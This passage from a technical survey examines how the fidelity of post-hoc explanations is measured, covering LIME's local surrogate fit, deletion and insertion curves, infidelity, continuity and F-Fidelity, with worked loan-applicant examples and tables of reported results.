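The score also depends on which inputs the sample contains, so *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines fidelity relative to a stated set of examples or distribution of inputs. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, shows how much this choice can matter when a model acts repeatedly in an environment. In one experiment, decision trees learned to copy programs that drove simulated cars. The largest trees matched the originals on more than 99.9% of unseen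 test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. One likely reason is that when a tree drives, its small deviations add up and take it into situations that the original program never met, so the test didn't include them. Bewley distinguishes fidelity on the situations that the original encounters from fidelity on those that the tree encounters, and a tree could do well on only one of these measures.

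When the sample is fixed, low agreement can largely be attributed to the surrogate rather than to the model's mistakes. Agreement compares the surrogate's output with the model's, so the surrogate is expected to reproduce even the model's wrong predictions. If the model is too complicated for any 15-node tree to match, then a 15-node tree is a poor description of it. The accuracy gap does not separate the surrogate's faults from the model's in this way, because it depends on the mistakes of both.

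*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) presents a method that falls between global and local explanation. It starts with hundreds of local surrogates, each describing the model near a single instance, and keeps a handful, often about five, that together imitate the model across a dataset. Because the group has a common set of inputs, a tester can measure the group's fidelity.

The method chooses the group of surrogates by scoring each instance with whichever surrogate fits it best, which can inflate the group's score. If the model outputs only yes or no, a group with one surrogate that always outputs yes and another that always outputs no would get a perfect score. A fair test on new instances has to choose the surrogate for each instance before anyone looks at the model's output. LIME does this by fitting a separate surrogate for every instance, but each surrogate has its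 own sample, so there is no longer a common set of inputs on which to judge them.

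## Why the fit of a local surrogate is a different quantity

Each of LIME's surrogates has its own fidelity score, even without a common set of inputs. What that score measures depends on how LIME generates its samples.

### How LIME explains one prediction

One of the examples that Ribeiro and colleagues used is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. To explain its output for one post, LIME works as follows:

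1. Give every word in the post a switch, which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. For images, the switches control patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and "off" means greyed out.
2. Choose at random how many words to keep, and then which ones. Repeat this thousands of times.
3. Turn each set of switches back into a post with missing words, run the black-box model on it, and record the output.
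4. Weight each sample by its closeness to the original post, using exp(−distance²/width²). The width is a setting, usually called the kernel width.
5. Use the lasso to pick at most K words, then fit a linear model to their switches. The fit minimises the sum of weight × (model's output − surrogate's output)².
6. Report the linear model's coefficients as the importance of the K words.

The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but for one post LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The word "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are about atheism.

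This procedure differs from global rule extraction in three ways that affect what a good fit means. The surrogate's inputs are on/off variables instead of the original features. The samples are altered copies of one instance instead of instances from a dataset. The LIME user also chooses how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance from that instance, which sets the size of the neighbourhood.

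### On/off inputs

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that on/off features cannot explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", greying out patches will not reveal that the tone was the reason. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, object more generally that fitting a surrogate with binary inputs to a model with continuous inputs "is not true function approximation", because the two functions have different domains.

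The problem is easiest to see with tables of numbers. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed how LIME's software handles such data by default. The software divides each feature's range into four bins that hold equal shares of the data. To make a sample, it picks a bin at random for each feature and then a value inside that bin. A feature's switch is 1 if the sample is in the same bin as the instance being explained, and 0 otherwise.

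Two loan applicants who share a bin on every feature therefore get the same surrogate and the same explanation, apart from random variation in the sampling. The surrogate gives both applicants the same output, so if the lender's model gives them different outputs, the surrogate must be wrong about at least one of them.

LIME's coefficient also depends on the number of bins. Suppose the model's output equals one feature, whose values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the instance has the value 1. With four bins, the instance falls into the bin from 0 to 5, where the average output is 2.5. The average over the other three bins is −0.83, so the coefficient is 2.5 + 0.83 = 3.33. With five bins, the instance falls into the middle bin, from −2 to 2. The average output is 0 both inside and outside this bin, so the coefficient is 0. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect for a linear model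 with ten features, where changing from four bins to five brought every LIME coefficient close to zero.

Both answers are calculated correctly. Being in the middle bin instead of another bin makes no difference on average. But a user who reads the 0 as "this feature does not matter" would be wrong, because the feature completely determines the output.

The fit is also poor. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. If all samples count equally, R² is about 0.06 with four bins and 0 with five. With four bins, it rises to about 0.57 for an instance in either outer bin. A straight line describes this model perfectly everywhere, so the low scores and the difference between them come from the bins.

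### Samples unlike the data

Rahnama's objection that surrogates learn from different data and labels goes back to an earlier experiment. In *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, Rahnama and Boström (2019) compared LIME's samples with real data in two settings from the original LIME paper. In one of them, the newsgroup classifier, they took the training posts most similar to each of 717 test posts and tested whether LIME's altered copies of the test post could have come from the same distribution. They then ran the same test on the model's outputs for the two sets.

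The other setting was an image classifier for ImageNet. Searching for similar images would have taken too much computation, so the study used random training images from the class the model had predicted. The table gives the share of tests that found a difference at the 5% level.

| Number of samples | Newsgroups, inputs | Newsgroups, outputs | ImageNet, inputs | ImageNet, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
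| 2 | 58% | 33% | 43% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

They conclude that randomly perturbing features is not a reliable way to generate data for LIME. The high rejection rates are less informative than they appear. With enough samples, a two-sample test will detect any difference, however small, and a difference was certain here because LIME's copies of a post contain only words from that post, while the neighbouring posts are complete texts by other people. The rejection rates mainly show how few samples the test needs to detect that difference.

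Rahnama and Boström also report that the measured difference increases with the number of samples. On ImageNet it is 0.64 with 5 samples and 65.32 with 500, which is 0.13 per sample in both cases. The measured difference between two fixed distributions should approach a constant as the number of samples grows, so the increase probably comes from multiplying the statistic by the sample size.

The same model labelled both sets, so the outputs differ because the inputs do. This is to be expected, especially for ImageNet, where an accurate classifier will usually be confident about ordinary pictures of a class and less confident about copies with patches greyed out.

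The experiment does establish that a surrogate's fit on LIME's samples is not evidence about its agreement with the model on similar real cases, so a tester has to measure that agreement separately. Like shuffling a column, LIME's sampling can also produce inputs for which nothing in training determined the model's output. Garreau and von Luxburg note that LIME's default sampling for tables draws each feature independently, which removes all correlations between features.

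Rahnama and Boström went on to ask whether the shift harms fidelity, which they defined as

fidelity = 1 / (1 + |f − g|)

where f is the model's output for the explained instance and g is the surrogate's. They found a negative correlation between shift and fidelity in some cases, and judged the fidelity scores to be little better than random. The scale makes that judgement hard to assess. If f and g are both probabilities, they differ by at most 1, so the score cannot fall below 0.5. (A linear surrogate can give values outside that range, and then the score can be lower.) A score of 0.5 looks like a coin toss but means the worst possible disagreement between two probabilities. Two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 would score about 0.77 on average.

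### Choosing the neighbourhood

In the loan example, applicant B's short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the model's output, but neither adds anything alone. Suppose LIME samples every on/off combination of these two features equally often, and multiplies a sample's weight by the same fraction for each feature switched off. A smaller fraction gives a narrower neighbourhood.

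| Weight multiplied by, per feature removed | Coefficient of each feature | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all samples count equally) | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 (roughly LIME's default with four features) | 2.2 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.89 |
| Almost 0 | 4 | Almost 1 |

With the widest neighbourhood, LIME gives each feature its Shapley score of 2, and with the narrowest it gives each one 4, the effect of correcting that problem alone. The neighbourhood's width therefore determines which of the two questions LIME answers, and the applicant cannot tell which from the output.

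Choosing the setting with the best fit would not solve this problem. The surrogate in the last row has an almost perfect R², yet it implies that correcting both problems would lower B's output by 8, when it would really fall by 4. This error barely affects R² because the sample with both features removed has almost no weight. This is a general feature of local fit, and Poyiadzi and colleagues describe it as a trade-off. Shrinking the region makes it easier for a simple surrogate to match the model, but the surrogate then applies to fewer cases. They call the size of the region "coverage" and argue that, for equal fit and simplicity, a surrogate with more coverage is better.

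The size of the region can even reverse the sign of a surrogate's coefficient. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network on two interlocking crescents of points and fitted surrogates to it inside circles of different sizes around one instance. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. Garreau and von Luxburg saw a sign change on wine data when they varied the kernel width, and call this "a worrying phenomenon". A user could be told that a feature raised the output or lowered it, depending on a setting they may not know about. Both signs can be correct for their own regions, as when a curve dips near the instance but rises overall.

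LIME's default neighbourhood may also be too wide to be local. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) separated the region used to fit a surrogate from the region used to judge it. They drew new points evenly from a ball around the instance and measured how well the surrogate's outputs separated points the model put in different classes (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). On the crescent data, with a random forest as the model, LIME agreed with the model better in large balls than in small ones. Its dividing lines for three instances had similar slopes, roughly following the overall boundary between the crescents, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each instance.

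They attribute the problem to LIME's sampling. LIME draws points from the whole range of the data and relies on weights to make the fit local, so features that matter everywhere can hide those that matter only nearby. Their alternative searches outwards from the instance until it finds the nearest point that the model classifies differently, then fits a linear surrogate to samples from a ball around that point. On credit card default data, LIME's fit averaged 0.67 when measured in a small ball around each instance. Optimising the kernel width raised this to 0.70, and the new method reached 0.85. On tennis match data, the figures were 0.85, 0.83 and 0.98.

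The new method is better at describing the nearest boundary, which is useful to an applicant who narrowly missed approval. But for someone rejected by a wide margin, that boundary may be far away, and the model's behavior there may not explain much about the person's score. The test has a similar limitation, because its measure is undefined if the ball lies entirely on one side of the boundary and so contains only one class.

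Han and colleagues show that LIME, a version of SHAP and six other methods all approximate the model locally, with different neighbourhoods and different measures of error. They also prove that no surrogate can be good for every neighbourhood unless it can match the model everywhere. However well a surrogate fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the distance between the model and the best available surrogate for the whole input space. They conclude that looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood is "futile". The proof constructs the second neighbourhood around an input chosen to be bad for the surrogate, so it doesn't show that two neighbourhoods of practical interest will conflict, although the loan table and the sign changes show that they sometimes do.

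### How recent papers measure fit

In 2025 and 2026, researchers were still using local fit to rank new versions of LIME. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, replace the linear surrogate with one made of several linear pieces and draw samples directly from a ball around the instance. They measure fit by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical gap between the surrogate's outputs and the black-box model's, on 50,000 synthetic samples per instance. On average, their method's error was 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method that also samples from a ball but keeps the linear surrogate.

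Neighbourhood size had a large effect here too. For a neural network trained on diabetes data, LIME's RMSE was 0.018 with a kernel width of 0.1, 0.242 with the default width and 0.465 with a width of 4. Shrestha and colleagues say the default is too wide to count as truly local. But a low RMSE is easy to achieve in a tiny region, because the model's output hardly changes there and even a surrogate that always predicted the same value would fit well.

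Some of LIME's errors are suspiciously large. On wine data with a simple Bayesian classifier, its RMSE was 0.848 at the widest setting, even though the outputs are probabilities and always predicting 0.5 would give an RMSE of at most 0.5. This is probably because the test samples come from the same ball-shaped distribution as the training samples for LEMON and the new method, while LIME is trained on samples from a different distribution. LEMON's error was already 47% lower than LIME's with the same form of surrogate, so a large part of the improvement over LIME may come from training on the kind of sample used in the test. Scoring all three methods on LIME's samples as well would show how large that part is.

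*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) instead uses R² on perturbed samples, which corrects for flat regions by comparing the surrogate with a constant. Its surrogate is a decision tree rewritten as a small neural network so that the splits can be gradual. The paper regards a high R² as a sign that the explanation is trustworthy, but it also measures whether explanations stay the same when the sampling is repeated and whether similar instances get similar explanations. Researchers who apply LIME tend to infer more from the score. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which explains models of energy use and equipment faults, takes a high local R² to mean that LIME's coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well, and treats stable coefficients as a sign that the linear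 approximation works.

Stable coefficients are weak evidence that a local surrogate fits. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, under mild conditions, LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, whether or not the surrogate fits. In the example with four bins, LIME would return a coefficient close to 3.33 on repeated runs, even though the surrogate's R² is 0.06. Instability is still a useful warning. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the random sampling around the instance as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

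Another problem arises if a tester measures fit on the same samples that trained the surrogate. Han and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, LIME's implementations hold back no samples, so a surrogate can overfit when samples are few. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, 2020) gives a mathematical bound on how much worse the explanations can be on unseen samples than on those used to fit them. In practice this is the easiest problem to fix, because new samples require only more queries to the model. Shrestha and colleagues' 50,000 samples serve this purpose.

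Even with new samples, the scores of different instances are not comparable. Averaging R² over a thousand applicants combines a thousand surrogates, each judged on its own neighbourhood. One applicant may score lower than another because the model is more complicated there, because a bin boundary falls in an awkward place, or because the neighbourhood is wider. Unlike with TREPAN, a low score can also come from the on/off inputs or the samples, so it is again unclear what to blame. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends checking the local R², describing the neighbourhood in which an explanation is valid, and reporting how the samples were generated.

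So testers can measure the fidelity of surrogates like LIME's, despite Rahnama's objection. But the result applies only to one neighbourhood, and it has no definite meaning unless the tester specifies that neighbourhood.

### What a perfect fit would show

Suppose a model outputs 0.9 for the instance x = (1, 1), where both features are switched on. A linear surrogate with coefficients 0.8 and 0.1 also outputs 0.9, and so does one with coefficients 0.1 and 0.8. Both match the model's output exactly, but they give the larger weight to different features. Rahnama and Boström's formula gives both a perfect score of 1. Requiring the contributions to add up to the output, as SHAP does, doesn't distinguish them either, because both pairs add up to 0.9.

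One more query separates them. With the second feature switched off, one surrogate outputs 0.8 and the other 0.1, and the model can agree with at most one. LIME makes thousands of such comparisons, so a good fit over all its samples is much better evidence than a match at the instance itself. (Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measure extends this comparison of predicted and actual changes to importance scores from any method.)

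The comparison works because LIME switches the features off independently. If the two features always occurred together, real data would contain only (1, 1) and (0, 0), and both surrogates would fit every case perfectly. LIME could still tell the features apart because it would also sample the unrealistic cases (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rahnama and Boström suggest sampling instead from real training instances near the one being explained. Those samples would be more realistic, but where features are strongly correlated, they would also make it harder to tell which feature the model uses.

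Even a perfect fit on every combination of switches does not determine the model. Two switches have four combinations, and countless models give the same four outputs but differ on the values in between. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of observation into a general test of whether an explanation is informative. The test starts with all the functions that the model could be, given its output for one instance, and keeps only those that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one, where complexity means how well the functions in a set can fit random noise.

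By this standard, many popular explanations fail unless the model is simple. One such explanation is the model's gradient at a point, which is how fast the output changes there with each feature. If we know only that the model is a smooth function, learning this gradient hardly restricts it, because a smooth function can have any slope at that point and then do almost anything a short distance away. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for SHAP when the model can be any decision tree. Gradients become informative if the model is known to change slowly and bend gently, and SHAP becomes informative if the model is known to be a shallow tree.

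They conclude that for complex models, local explanations "do not provide any tangible information whatsoever about the decision function". This claim is stronger than the proofs support, since they concern how much an explanation narrows down the *whole* function. An applicant who learns that a small increase in utilisation would have raised their score has learned something true about their own case, even if it reveals nothing about other applicants.

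Their other remedy is to guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region instead of at a single point. Reporting a surrogate's fit together with its neighbourhood is a step towards this but not a guarantee, because R² is an average, and a surrogate with a high R² can still be far off on some samples.

### Agreeing on the answer but not on the sentences

*Surrogate Fidelity*, a 2026 study of open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, examines how far agreement on outputs can diverge from agreement on reasons in practice. Unlike LIME's surrogates, the ones in this study are other language models that were not fitted to imitate the model they stand in for.

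The researchers gave eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families the 3,270 prompts in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, each with a passage of text. For each prompt, they recorded the model's log-odds, which show how strongly it favoured "true" over "false". They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how far the log-odds moved. For every pair of models, they fitted a straight line to predict one model's numbers from the other's and calculated how much of the variation it explained. The table gives the medians.

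| Prompts | Agreement on outputs | Agreement on the effects of deleting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models right, answer "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both models right, answer "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Over all the prompts, the models agreed much more on the outputs than on which sentences mattered. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered agreement on the effects to 0.168. Random variation in the models' answers cannot explain the gap for sentences, because each model's results agreed with its own repeat runs at 0.913 or better. However, agreement of about 0.175 would remain if the models responded only to a sentence's role in the prompt and the answers they had given, and not to its content.

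The outputs form two clusters, one for "true" and one for "false", so two models that usually give the same answer will appear to agree closely just because their outputs fall into the same clusters. In the lower rows of the table, most of the gap disappears among items with the same correct answer. Where both models were right, they agreed *more* on the sentences than on the outputs. Part of this reversal comes from the selection, since keeping only correct answers leaves outputs on one side of zero, where they vary less. The study shows that high overall agreement on outputs can consist largely of getting the same answers, which is poor evidence that two models use the same parts of the text. It does not show that models always agree more on answers than on reasons.

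The gap would probably be smaller for a surrogate fitted by LIME's method. LIME trains its surrogate on the black-box model's outputs after parts of the input are deleted, so a surrogate that closely matches those outputs must also match the effects of the deletions. Independent language models aren't trained to match each other in this way, so two of them can agree on complete texts but respond differently to altered ones.

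The quality of a surrogate also varied from prompt to prompt. The best open surrogate for GPT-4o was Qwen 2.5-14B. In the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported its answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential passage sentence 82% of the time. Picking at random would have been right 29% of the time, and picking by word overlap 63%. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Its success rate was no higher on the prompts where it was most confident in its own answer.

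## Changing one input and querying the same model

The most common replacement for the two older tests takes one instance, changes the features that its explanation ranks highest, and runs the black-box model again. If those features mattered, the output should change. Like LIME, the test queries the model on altered inputs, but it does not fit a surrogate to the outputs. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, describe this test as the most widely used way to evaluate explanations. It needs no retraining, and it scores each explanation separately, which ROAR cannot do.

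### Deletion, preservation and insertion

Rahnama defines two such measures. Let x be the instance, and let x′ be a copy in which a fill value, such as the average, replaces the K features that the explanation ranks highest. Then

deletion = |f(x′) − f(x)| / |x′ − x|

and a good explanation scores high. Dividing by the size of the change stops a method from winning just by picking features that lie far from the fill value. Preservation uses the same formula but replaces the K lowest-ranked features, so a good explanation scores low.

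The tester has to choose K, and a different K can change the winner. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid the choice by removing more and more of an image and averaging over the whole curve. Their deletion curve tracks the probability of the predicted class as the highest-ranked pixels disappear. Their insertion curve starts from a blurred image and tracks the probability as the highest-ranked pixels return. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, write the two scores as averages over several shares q of the image:

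deletion score = average of p(x with the top-ranked share q replaced)

insertion score = average of p(x with the bottom-ranked share q replaced)

where p is the probability of the predicted class. A good explanation has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. If both tests use the same fill value, the insertion curve is the preservation curve read backwards.

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on human judgement. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road under it, an explanation that highlights the road is correct, but it would score lower when compared with a box that a person drew around the car.

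Applicant A from the loan example, who has all four problems, shows how the curves work. The reference applicant's output counts as 0. One explanation ranks A's features by Shapley score. The other ranks them greedily, at each step removing the feature whose removal lowers the output most.

| Ranking | Output as features are removed | Average | Output as features return | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
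| Shapley: delinquency, inquiries, history, utilisation | 6.5, 4, 0, 0 | 2.6 | 3, 5.5, 5.5, 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Greedy: utilisation, delinquency, inquiries, history | 5.5, 2.5, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 0, 3, 5.5, 9.5 | 4.5 |

The greedy ranking scores better on deletion and the Shapley ranking scores better on insertion, even though the model follows a simple, known formula. The results differ because history and utilisation contribute only when both are present. Removing either one takes away the full 4, but restoring one adds nothing until the other is also restored.

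In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues combine the tests by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, hoping that the effects of unnatural images will partly cancel out. For applicant A, the difference is 3.25 for the Shapley ranking and 2.5 for the greedy one. The Shapley ranking therefore wins, but the subtraction gives no reason to weight the two tests equally.

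A variant called *c-Eval* (2019) holds the explanation's features fixed and searches for the smallest change to the rest of the input that alters the prediction. The larger this change, the better the explanation scores. Listing more features can raise the score, so the comparison is fair only between explanations of similar size. The search uses techniques for building adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a model, so the score also depends partly on how easily the model is fooled. Dividing the score by the change needed when no features are fixed partly corrects for this dependence.

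### Infidelity

The two curves use only the order of the features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also test the size of the scores. They draw a random change I, subtract it from the input, and compare the change in output that the scores φ predict with the change that occurs:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here φ·I multiplies each feature's score by the change in that feature and adds up the results. Lower is better.

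Suppose the tester switches off one of applicant A's four problems at a time. The Shapley scores predict a drop of 2 for history and 2 for utilisation, but the output drops by 4 in each case. Their predictions for delinquency and inquiries are exact, so their infidelity is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2. Scores of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 would have an infidelity of 0. If the tester instead switches off all four problems at once, the Shapley scores correctly predict a drop of 9.5 and have an infidelity of 0, while the other scores predict 13.5 and have an infidelity of 16. Which explanation has the lower infidelity therefore depends on which changes the tester chooses.

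Yeh and colleagues prove that which explanation has the lowest infidelity depends on the input changes used in the test. Gradients are optimal for tiny changes to one feature, the effects of removing single features are optimal for exactly those removals, and Shapley values are optimal for a particular mixture of removals. A method can therefore score best because the tester happened to choose changes that favor it, so the tester needs to justify that choice separately.

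Infidelity is closer to a measure of a local surrogate's fit than to the reverse of fidelity in rule extraction, and Rahnama warns against confusing infidelity with the latter. If a linear surrogate g with coefficients φ matches the model exactly at x, then φ·I equals g(x) − g(x − I). Because g(x) = f(x), the expression inside the large brackets reduces to f(x − I) − g(x − I). Infidelity is then the surrogate's average squared error on altered copies of one instance, whereas fidelity in rule extraction is a rate of agreement on held-out cases. Infidelity also has no upper limit and depends on the scale of the output, so its values cannot be compared directly between models.

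### Features that wrongly score zero

Removing features one at a time fails when one feature can stand in for another. Suppose a model computes f = max(x₁, x₂), and a tester examines its output at (1, 1), removing a feature by setting it to 0. Removing x₁ leaves max(0, 1) = 1, and removing x₂ leaves max(1, 0) = 1, so both features score zero, even though removing both lowers the output to 0.

An explanation that gives both features a score of 0 therefore has an infidelity of 0, the best possible, when the tester removes one feature at a time, even though the model uses only those two features. The Shapley scores, 0.5 each, have an infidelity of 0.25. If the tester also removes both features together and weights the three cases equally, the Shapley scores do better, with an infidelity of 0.17 compared with 0.33 for the zeros.

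An explanation that names only x₁ gets opposite scores on two measures that Shanklin and colleagues discuss. DeYoung and others designed both measures for explanations that select words from a text. Sufficiency is the drop in the output when the model receives only the selected words, and should be low. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the model receives everything else, and should be high. On the max model, keeping x₁ alone preserves the output, so sufficiency is perfect. Deleting x₁ changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is as bad as it can be. Both results are accurate, since x₁ is enough to produce the output but not necessary for it.

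The fill value can also produce a zero. If an applicant's utilisation equals the average, replacing it with the average does not change the model's output, and Rahnama's deletion formula then divides 0 by 0. In Rahnama's example, a logistic regression uses two features, but filling with averages gives the second one no importance for most instances. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem in integrated gradients, which gives black pixels a score of zero when its reference is a black image.

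Whether the zero is an error depends on the question. This applicant's utilisation is average, so zero is a fair answer for someone comparing them with the average applicant, but it is the wrong answer for an applicant who wants to know whether paying down a credit card would help.

### Comparing explanations of nearby inputs

Continuity leaves the model's output aside and tests whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Writing g(x) for the explanation of x, Rahnama's version is

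continuity = largest value of |g(x) − g(x′)| / |x − x′|

over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x. Lower is better. Yeh and colleagues use a close relative, max-sensitivity, which omits the division.

They point out that an explanation that never changes does best by this standard. A lender that sent every applicant the same list would get a perfect score. So they don't recommend minimising sensitivity on its own. They average each explanation over nearby inputs, which lowered both sensitivity and infidelity in most of their experiments.

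A correct explanation can also fail the test. Rahnama describes an instance so close to a decision boundary that a little noise moves some copies across it. The model's output changes abruptly and the explanations change with it, so the method scores worse for accurately reflecting the model's behavior. Rahnama attributes this to the model violating the Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes.

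A model whose output never changes faster than its inputs can still have very different explanations at nearby inputs. One example is max(x₁, x₂), with the gradient as the explanation. At (1.01, 1) the output depends only on x₁, so the gradient is (1, 0), and at (1, 1.01) it depends only on x₂, so the gradient is (0, 1). The inputs are 0.014 apart and the explanations are 1.41 apart, a ratio of 100. Moving the two points closer together can make the ratio arbitrarily large, though both explanations remain correct.

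### When the altered input is unfamiliar

Deletion and insertion tests rely on the model responding sensibly to inputs with missing parts. Hooker and colleagues compared ImageNet results with and without retraining on such inputs, and showed that most of a drop in accuracy can occur because the altered inputs are unfamiliar to the model.

Petsiuk and colleagues recognised this difficulty and warn that a classifier may label an oval region as a balloon when it is inserted into a plain background. They therefore insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image, which has fewer sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred patches from the surroundings. They also say they adopted the blurred background because it gave every method a higher score, but higher scores aren't evidence that it makes the test more accurate.

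In Rahnama's main example, a network labels a photograph as an indigo bunting, and LIME marks the bird's body as important. When the tester blanks out the body, the network still recognises a bird, so LIME gets a bad score. Rahnama attributes this to the network, arguing that its outputs on altered images are unreliable. That is possible, but the network may instead recognise the bird from its head or from the outline of the blank patch. It may also have relied on the background from the start, in which case the bad score is correct. The tester cannot tell which of these happened from the new output alone.

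The result also depends on which of the model's outputs the test measures. Cai and colleagues show that a feature can raise a class's raw score and still lower its probability, because classifiers convert the raw scores of all classes into probabilities that sum to 1. Suppose a patch of fur adds 1 to the raw score for "dog" and 2 to the raw score for "wolf". Removing the patch lowers the scores from 2 and 1.5 to 1 and −0.5, but raises the probability of "dog" from 62% to 82%. A deletion test on probabilities would penalise an explanation that correctly said the patch raises the raw score for "dog".

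### Training the model to accept gaps

One solution to the problem of unfamiliar inputs is to train the model on them. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) do this with RoBERTa in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. RoBERTa's pretraining masks only a small share of the tokens in a text, but a deletion curve requires masking up to 100% of them, and ordinary fine-tuning for a task may make the model lose its ability to handle masked tokens. Madsen et al. therefore fine-tune it on batches in which half of the texts are intact and the other half have a random share of their tokens masked, anywhere from none to all.

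Across the 16 datasets Madsen and colleagues used, the new training did not reduce accuracy on intact texts, though it took up to about twice as many passes through the data. With every token masked, ordinary models were less accurate than always guessing the most common class, while models given the new training were about as accurate as that guess. Madsen and colleagues also tested whether masked texts produced unusual activity inside the network. With the new training, they consistently found none, except on a few datasets at 100% masking. Such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that none remain.

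They then ran the recursive masking procedure from Madsen's earlier work without retraining. On SST-2, a set of sentences classified by sentiment, integrated gradients scored 45% when the signs of its attributions were ignored, compared with 33% under recursive ROAR. A score of zero means no better than random masking. Masking one word at a time and recording the signed effect scored 171%, and searching for the most damaging masking order scored 187%.

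Scores can exceed 100% because the scale treats removing all the information as the maximum damage. A signed explanation can do more damage by removing only the evidence for the right answer and leaving the evidence for a wrong one. The search also optimises the same quantity that the test measures, which partly explains why it ranks first.

This approach suits a developer who can deploy the specially trained model, because the tested model is then the deployed one. It does not help an auditor with a model that someone else has already trained. Zheng and colleagues propose F-Fidelity for existing models. They fine-tune one copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and use it to test every explanation method, so no explanation can leak information through its masks. They then remove a random subset of the features that an explanation ranks highest, but never more than the share they masked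 in fine-tuning.

To check the test, they took explanations from a standard method and replaced growing shares of them with random noise. A good test should rank the explanations from least to most noisy. The table shows how closely each test's ranking matched that order when important pixels were removed from images classified by a ResNet. The signs are reversed from the original so that 1 means the correct order and −1 means exactly backwards. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that also removes features at random but does no fine-tuning.

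| Images and explanation method | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, plain removal and ROAR tended to rank the noisier explanations higher. When the tester instead kept the important pixels and removed others, all four tests ranked the explanations correctly in every row. On sensor data from boilers, however, the scores for this second version were 0.22 for plain removal, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

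This is good evidence that F-Fidelity is sensitive to noise, but it assumes that the original explanations were better than noise. Adding noise also tends to scatter a map, so a test that merely favors compact shapes could do well too. The limit on removal is also a problem in the max example, where a tester who may remove only one of the two features will never see the output change. Because Zheng and colleagues query a fine-tuned copy, the objection that ROAR tests a different model still partly applies to F-Fidelity.

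Explanations of a model that nobody understands are hard to grade, a problem Cai and colleagues call the "paradox of explanation evaluation". As a compromise, they retrain only the last layer, and they also give each method a single score. The score is the area between two accuracy curves, one from retraining with the highest-ranked pixels kept and the other from retraining with the pixels that have the largest absolute attributions removed. Integrated gradients scored 21.5 on ResNet-50 but only 3.3 on the Swin transformer, and adding noise raised both scores to 30. Plain gradients scored 2.8 and −5.0, respectively. A negative score means that the supposedly important pixels were less useful than the rest.

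### How far the measures agree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to ambiguity in the word "faithful" rather than to measurement error. The word doesn't specify what an explanation claims, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim or how to combine the results, and they argue that only the explanation's purpose can settle these choices.

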